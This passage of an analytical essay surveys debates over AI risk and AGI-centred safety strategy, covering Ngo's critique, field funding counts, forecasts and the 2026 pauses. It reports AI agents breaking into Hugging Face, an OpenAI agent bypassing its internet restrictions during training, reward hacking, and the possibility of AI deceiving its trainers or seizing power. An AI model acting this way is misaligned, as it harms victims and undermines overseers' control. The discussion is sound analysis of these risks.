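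Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. A commenter replied that training is much cruder than this suggests. Engineers can adjust every connection, but they use a simple score and update rule, and often choose the score by trial and error.

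Another reply was that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. If a person can work out how an AI system might deceive the people training it, a more capable system might too. The same commenter complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the setting as artificial. The complaint is partly fair, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out if the theory were wrong.

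One reader who found the argument for doom fairly convincing thought it didn't need "alien" preferences, because a person with vastly more power than everyone else would also be dangerous just from wanting different things from other people. The reader wished Barnett and colleagues had answered this version, but someone else objected that it would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which reprints the essay with replies between the paragraphs, the critic S.K. says Yudkowsky's love of metaphors hurts how people see his arguments but doesn't make them less relevant to reality.

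Barnett and colleagues are right that vivid stories are no substitute for tests. But they also forecast that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which people can notice and correct faults. They compare systems at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. This is a reasonable guess, though evidence from present systems can't confirm it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the evidence they had asked for, since it involved real agents and a real victim, but it doesn't establish that those agents had alien preferences.

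### Borretti's irrefutable utopia

In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) criticizes hopes about AGI rather than fears of it. He says many people who build AI or work on its safety share a plan to solve alignment, build superintelligence and let it take over the world for everyone's benefit.

Borretti objects that people can use the word "aligned" to answer any question about what happens next. If someone asks what becomes of democracy when the state no longer needs anyone's labour, the reply is that an aligned AI would take care of it, and that if the result were bad, the AI wouldn't have been aligned. He compares this to solving politics by finding the right dictator, who will choose the right successor, and so on for ever. He concludes that people should suspect the idea of an aligned superintelligence of being "incoherent and born of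 motivated reasoning".

Nothing in his post suggests that superintelligence would be harmless. If he is right, the danger is worse than many safety researchers think, because the usual plan for avoiding it is confused.

A defender of alignment could answer that "a cure for cancer" is also good by definition, and that this doesn't make medicine incoherent. Still, a doctor who answered every question about a patient by promising a cure would be a poor one. Researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system does what its makers intend, and a real system can fail to do that. Borretti's complaint is fair against people who treat the name of a solution as if it were the solution. His remark about motivated reasoning adds little, because people's motives don't determine whether the idea is coherent. He also infers what some people want from their liking for Iain Banks's novels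 about benevolent machines, which is thin evidence.

### When agreement is the evidence

Origins matter much more when people offer agreement as evidence. One reviewer, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls being excited about the book because so many respected researchers had signed the 2023 statement, and hoping to learn why they were concerned, but the book didn't provide the explanation the reviewer wanted. A reader in that position knows that the researchers signed but not why, and how strong the signatures are as evidence depends on how the signatories came to agree.

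A standard formula in statistics gives an idea of how much to discount them. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m people made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

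m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about three.

| Correlation of errors | 100 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However large the group becomes, its combined estimate is never worth more than that of 1/r independent people, where r is the correlation between members' errors. If r is 0.3, adding 900 more people like the first 100 adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion. Adding one equally good judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a full independent opinion, if whoever combined the estimates gave that judge enough weight.

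The correlation here is between people's mistakes, and agreement alone doesn't establish it. Fifty people who read the same thermometer may all say it is freezing because it is. But if the thermometer is broken, they will all be wrong, even if none has spoken to the others. AI researchers who trained in the same way and read the same papers could make correlated mistakes without any contagion.

Nobody knows the value of r for AI risk. Measuring it would require comparing people's errors, which nobody could do after extinction. The best substitute would be to ask the same people for forecasts about the next year or two and check whether their errors tend to go in the same direction. The calculation applies equally to sceptics, who may also have learned from one another which forecasts sound sensible.

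A person's record matters in a similar way. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres criticises Yudkowsky for continuing to predict doom after his earlier prophecies failed. David Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions one such prediction, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. These failures are a good reason not to take Yudkowsky's word for the next prediction, but as Shariatmadari says, a person can be a "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

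Discounting the consensus doesn't weaken the arguments or experiments. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book raises questions that knowing who Yudkowsky's friends are doesn't help answer: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Some of the evidence that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards came from outside the AI safety community. In a 1998 experiment, researchers trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay cited this experiment to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting the problem. Whether or not that is fair to him, the experiment makes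 the problem more credible, because the researchers encountered it in their own work without a theory that AI would cause a catastrophe.

Social influence can still affect which arguments people look for. If 50 people spend their careers thinking of ways AI could go wrong and two look for reasons it won't, the first group will produce more arguments, whatever the truth is. Readers can judge each argument on its merits, but the number of arguments on each side is a poor guide to which side is right. Readers also have to take some evidence on trust, since few people outside a company can rerun a test on a model it hasn't released.

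### Motives for calm

The sociologist David Bloor proposed in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that sociologists should use the same kinds of cause to explain true and false beliefs. They would ask what social conditions helped lead both Galileo's supporters and his opponents to their views, instead of crediting the evidence for one side and the Church for the other. Bloor wanted the same question asked about sociologists' own beliefs. Anyone who explains fear of AI by status and money should therefore also look for the role of status and money in confidence in AI.

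In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) offers a memetic explanation for enthusiasm about AI replacing people. He argues that most people who build AI know the basic argument that it could be dangerous, but also want to see themselves as heroes. Becoming obsolete is sad, extinction is horrible to think about, and several centuries of success have taught people that technology makes life better. A story in which AI systems are humanity's worthy children relieves all of this discomfort.

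In Kulveit's account, nobody has to invent the story deliberately. People combine ideas they already have, such as the inevitability of progress or sympathy for other kinds of mind, and the combinations that bring the most relief are likely to spread. Milder ideas can also bring relief, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AGI, or that the risk isn't that high. He expects the pressure to adopt such ideas to be strongest on people closest to the work.

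Torres also gives a social explanation of the wish to replace humanity, which the Center for Genetics and Society traces to the TESCREAL ideologies. Torres groups many safety researchers with the people who want to be replaced. Kulveit, a safety researcher, thinks the wish is mistaken and dangerous. Both oppose it, but they differ widely on whom to group with its supporters.

A critical commenter under Kulveit's essay (apparently Ngo, to whom another commenter attributes the main point) wrote that it is bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. The commenter recommended describing how memeplexes work in neutral terms, then arguing that successionism is wrong, and only then explaining why people believe it. The commenter added that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had notes for an essay on the "doom memeplex",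 and that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of which ideology it is. If so, the feeling of having seen through a belief is not a reliable sign that it is false, because the same explanation would weaken a true belief.

Another commenter, appealing to reliabilism, argued that hardly any belief will survive if people explain beliefs as ways of relieving discomfort and ignore the possibility that the believers reasoned well. For instance, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that fearing AI appeals to people partly because it gives them a sense of having secret and important knowledge. Someone else wondered whether an extremely high estimate of doom might be the comfortable belief, because further bad news hardly hurts and a person who thinks humanity is almost certainly lost doesn't have to feel that their own failure made the difference.

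The relief of discomfort can explain calm, alarm or joy at being replaced, and an explanation that fits all three can't show which is mistaken. Kulveit defended his choice of example by saying that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms he describes. These may be good reasons to reject successionism, but the first is about the belief itself and the second is an appeal to expert agreement, so he too needed reasons beyond the psychological explanation.

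Many people have personal reasons to stay calm about AI. Andreessen invests in technology, and the founders of Mechanize make their living by automating work. An engineer with shares in an AI company who decided that its product might kill people would have to choose between her income and her conscience, unless she could persuade herself that her job helped. Shariatmadari writes that ordinary readers also have "every incentive to disbelieve" Yudkowsky and Soares, since nobody wants to be about to die. People can also profit from alarm, as Jessica Taylor argued about early estimates of AGI. These incentives don't make Barnett and colleagues wrong about gradient descent, or researchers paid by a safety institute wrong about rewards.

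### Ngo's own use of a social explanation

Ngo doesn't dismiss the danger of AI, so he can't be dismissing it because of where the fear came from. But he could make a similar mistake about people's plans. C. S. Lewis called this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that someone is wrong and goes straight on to explain how he became so foolish.

The loop in Ngo's June post describes why people might fix their attention on controlling AGI whether or not this was the best plan, but it gives no reason to think the plan is bad. He argues for that separately in his August history. The community meant to keep alignment ahead of capabilities, but he argues that its research and companies pushed capabilities forward instead. Anyone who disputes his account of what happened at OpenAI and DeepMind is disputing facts about the plan's results. The comment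 on Kulveit recommends making that kind of argument first, but Ngo published his after describing the loop.

His case is weaker when he treats insincerity as if it counted against an argument. He infers that some researchers never really believed language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Even if he is right about them, language models might still have been safer.

Ngo's distrust of arguments that justify taking a powerful job is easier to defend, because it concerns how reliably people judge such arguments. If researchers who want to join AGI companies tend to accept any reason for joining, others learn very little from the fact that they accepted one. That is a reason to check the argument again, preferably with someone who doesn't want the job. The argument may still hold up, though Ngo sometimes writes as though it couldn't.

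Bloor's principle also applies to Ngo. A former insider can win attention by exposing his old colleagues, and Ngo has had reasons to feel bitter. Rejecting his arguments on those grounds would be a mistake, but readers have to take his word for much of what he remembers.

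## Whether AGI-centred strategy crowds out alternatives

People have counted the field's researchers, grants and papers, so judging how narrow its plans are doesn't have to depend on anyone's memory. Deciding what a count should measure is harder. One person may study the inside of a neural network to help an AGI company stay ahead, and another may do so to give regulators something to inspect, but a survey will list both as interpretability researchers.

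One could sort most projects by asking whether they would still be useful if no company or country ever gained a decisive lead, and whether they would still be useful if AGI were 40 years away. Protecting hospital computers meets both criteria and joining an AGI company to steer it meets neither, but much of the field lies in between. For example, testing whether a model can break into computers helps a company decide whether to release it, but it also helps hospitals know what to prepare for. The existing counts don't sort projects this way, so they show only roughly where people and money go.

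### Researchers and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Only three active organisations, with eight people in total, specialised in agent foundations, the research Ngo favours. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, which campaign to halt or restrict the most advanced AI, had 35 people. The agent foundations and campaign groups together made up about 4 per cent of the field.

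The number of safety researchers inside AGI companies is much less certain. The same analysis counts 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or 14 per cent of the technical total, but commenters thought this was too low. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people, mostly in company teams that prepare models for release, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's output until it behaves acceptably. Including them would raise the companies' share to about half. They belong in the count if making a chatbot follow instructions is safety research rather than product development, a distinction that Ngo thinks no longer holds.

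Safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five companies that Arb Research compared. People who join a company to steer it are therefore heavily outnumbered there, even if they make up a large share of the safety field.

AI safety research may also be narrow because language models are convenient to experiment on and conferences favour experiments. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026, and a count that used a language model to read titles and abstracts classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Of these, 657 were about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave as intended, but only 27 were about agent foundations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Outsiders now write most of these papers, so a narrative shared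 within the safety community can't easily explain their choice of topics. The count does miss a lot of agent foundations work, which tends to appear on forums.

### Funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists grants worth about $570 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of this, or 72 per cent. The listed funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, though that figure also covers other catastrophic risks.

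One organisation provides so much of the money that its preferences could narrow the field even if nobody else shared them. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. But Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2025, so the 2024 split may not reflect what it funds now.

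In July 2026 the field's main funder announced one of its largest grants, $160 million for Resolution, the organisation that offered Ngo a post and then withdrew it. The grant complicates Ngo's argument, because it went to an organisation that had been ready to employ one of its harshest critics to work on his preferred alternative. The withdrawal supports his complaint about conformity but not the idea that nobody would fund such research.

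Researchers who avoid the companies still need money, and those with few possible funders have to care what each one thinks. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and another donor, withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it objected to. Ngo also has some influence over funding. Manifund lists him among 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

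Some of the money also goes to work that doesn't depend on controlling AGI. Tallinn's priorities include AI for healthcare and for assisting human intelligence, as well as liability laws and off-switches. The OpenAI Foundation, expected to be the second-largest funder in 2026 at $250 million, focuses partly on resilience to biological and cyber attacks. By November it hadn't published a list of its resilience grants. If it spends as planned, much of the new money for resilience will come from a foundation with a large stake in an AGI company.

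Money is an imperfect measure. Ngo argues that the field lacks talent far more than funding, and that money cannot buy talent.

People's stated priorities are another guide. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a gathering of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey, in which they could choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came first, while technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15 per cent. Seventy-three per cent wanted more work on the risk that people would use AI to seize power permanently, but opinion leaned slightly towards less work on the risk that AI systems would seize it for themselves. The apparent change of direction is therefore partly a shift in concern from AI systems taking control to people using AI to take it.

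Jan Kulveit objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and promoted memos favouring that priority. He thought the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. The organisers replied that many guests would have formed their views beforehand. Ngo suggested judging such meetings by whether they invite the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought, and gave this one a middling score.

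### Agent foundations and its doubters

One problem in agent foundations involves two computer programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate. If each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both cooperate. Researchers hope to develop results like this into a general theory of agents.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo explains why he thinks the field neglected this work. MIRI valued a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build safe AGI from scratch. Paul Christiano wanted to align the kind of neural network that companies were already building, and treated this as an alternative to understanding intelligence. Ngo thinks both overlooked the possibility that companies would build AGI without understanding it and that a theory of agents would then help people align it.

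An early contributor to the research on cooperating programs commented on Ngo's first instalment that agent foundations has little to do with the AI systems now being developed, and that he enjoys it as mathematics but dislikes overselling it. Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. That is a reason to try, but his examples are all successes, and he accepted that not every field has turned out to be so simple.

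Ngo has more trouble with a problem raised in the comments on *What just happened?*, which is that a real theory of intelligence could help people build more powerful AI as well as control it. He called this a deep gap in his argument that he would need to bridge. He has intuitions about why conceptual work favours alignment, but the researchers he criticises had intuitions too.

Agent foundations research is one clear case of crowding out. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, while the rest of the field was growing quickly, because it had concluded that research was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. The short deadline therefore pushed a leading group away from the slowest alternative. But MIRI turned to warning the public and policymakers and campaigning for a halt, which most of the field wasn't doing either.

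Some people can decline to join the race to AGI. Ngo's example is David Holz, whose image-generation company, Midjourney, grew without venture capital. His case shows that a founder can run a successful AI company without racing to build AGI, but an image generator doesn't have to beat OpenAI to survive. Ngo asks more of the alignment community, which he thinks has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He wants it to "halt, melt, and catch fire", meaning its members should stop and admit they don't yet know what to do.

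### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an alternative that requires no theory of agents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, even if laboratories improve it quickly.

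They want governments to focus on resilience, including better cyber defences, ways to detect accidents and a supply of experts outside industry. They oppose plans that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and fail badly if one of those few makes a mistake. Nearly everything they recommend would be useful long before AGI and without anyone having a decisive lead.

The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is its reliance on slow adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the harm did not depend on anyone buying or deploying a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedy was ordinary security, such as stronger barriers around the test and faster detection. That is a reasonable answer for the July attack, but if AI systems become able to defeat those defences faster than people can improve them, resilience will not be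 enough without limits on the systems themselves.

### Deadlines for something nobody can define

Ngo also criticises people in the field for setting deadlines based on an AGI they can't define. He had the same difficulty in 2022, when he told AXRP that AGI meant AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence people have. He called this "not a very precise definition", since nobody understood general intelligence.

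A vague endpoint can still justify urgency. A town beside a rising river doesn't need to agree on how much water counts as a flood before it starts building a wall that will take five years to finish. The same reasoning applies to AGI if every plausible definition gives a date that calls for the same action.

Vagueness does harm when the definition changes what someone should do. The leaders surveyed in February gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. One said the date would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only work on computers. Suppose a student can start safety work now and do one unit of useful work a year, or train for four years and then do three units a year. If work after AGI arrives counts for nothing, the totals are:

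| Years until AGI | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 15 | 15 | 33 |

She should train if she has seven years left, as in the survey's median, but if she has four to six, as under the narrower definition, starting now is at least as good. To decide, she needs to know which abilities would make her work useless and when to expect them, not just that "AGI is near".

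Plans that depend on acting at the last moment are even more vulnerable, because someone who wants to save society's willingness to pause until just before AGI has to be able to tell when AGI is about to arrive.

### The record of "AI 2027"

Some forecasters do make dated predictions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario. In the scenario, an AI company has systems by March 2027 that can replace its best programmers, and it has superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 an especially likely year, though their median estimates were later.

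They graded the scenario in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the events they described were on schedule. For example, they had expected AI systems to solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but the best score that August was about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the automated programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

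The authors chose what to grade and how to weigh it, so an outside examiner might have reached a different figure. The usefulness of a precise forecast also depends on the benchmark it uses. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because many of the problems the company audited had tests that rejected correct answers.

Their later revisions have gone in both directions. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected AI to become able to do all of an AGI company's coding in late 2029. In "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", he, Lifland and their colleague Halstead moved their dates earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028, partly because the length of the tasks AI systems could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months. If they had only wanted to maintain an alarming deadline, they would have had little reason to move it later and then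 earlier again.

These forecasters are also much less certain than the scenario's title suggests. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2195. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Anyone who takes those ranges seriously needs plans for next year as well as plans that will still make sense in 50 years.

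A strategy can define AGI more precisely and still be centred on it. "AI 2027" replaces a vague AGI with an automated programmer, but the programmer matters because it speeds up AI research until one project pulls far ahead. "AI 2027" therefore makes the decisive moment easier to recognise without testing whether there will be one.

### Better norms or more power

A September 2026 reply to Ngo accepted his claim that money and power had corrupted the field, but said he was repeating the field's political naivety. It argued that a flawed regulator affects the world more than a blog post with better norms, and that turning inwards would waste the best chance yet to get governments to act.

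The reply proposed dividing the field into intellectual, political and capital arms. The intellectual arm would keep high standards and have authority over the others, which would promote its ideas to governments and investors. The reply also recommended learning from people in nuclear power, biotechnology, epidemiology and financial regulation, and using laws and insurance to make companies pay for the risks they create.

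Insurance and liability are good alternatives to AGI-centred plans, because an insurer can charge for the risk of a break-in without deciding whether the intruder was AGI. The division into arms is less convincing. If the political and capital arms control the money, the intellectual arm will have trouble directing them, and its members will have the same reasons as before to avoid criticising them. Ngo's argument about norms is meant to address that problem, but his plan gives a small group of honest researchers no way to make a company follow their advice.

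The critic who asked in August whether the community had underestimated its own power looked for other strategies that had been open to it. The best was a joint test of AI systems run by an independent body. Once any system passed an agreed threshold, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would stop training stronger ones until they met safety conditions. In practice the companies made separate, inconsistent promises. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". DeepMind's framework allowed it to consider whether rivals had already released something equally dangerous.

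The critic doubted that a pact among three companies would have lasted. By July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 was roughly level with one of OpenAI's best models, so the pact would have needed to include xAI or restrain it. That would have required action by investors, chip suppliers or a government.

Both sides can cite this list. Ngo can point out that even a critic looking for alternatives came up with ways to manage the companies closest to AGI. The critic can reply that the danger lies with these companies, and that people who worry about nuclear war likewise spend most of their time on countries with nuclear weapons.

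### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 the companies began to do some of what campaigners had asked. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic halted some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that the company would stop all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model.

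These pauses were short relative to the pace of AI progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, stopping all work for two weeks leaves that length about 8 per cent lower than it would have been, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. But the companies paused because of particular failures, without first agreeing on whether they were close to AGI. Earlier proposals for a pause had often relied on undefined thresholds.

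Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators whatever others did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

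Ngo's side can make a strong case from these events. Amodei argued for a slower pace partly because he thought recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", so he was still focused on the decisive moment. The same few companies would set the pace, and their leaders would remain the central figures. OpenAI also kept its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company can still be trying to get there first even if it slows down for a month.

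The best evidence for the view that the range of strategies has widened is the companies' agreement on outside evaluators. Such evaluators would be useful even if no company ever gained a decisive lead or AGI were 40 years away, because existing systems have already broken into other organisations. Coordination on pace is the part of Amodei's plan that depends most on there being a dangerous threshold, and the companies had made no comparable commitment on it by early October.
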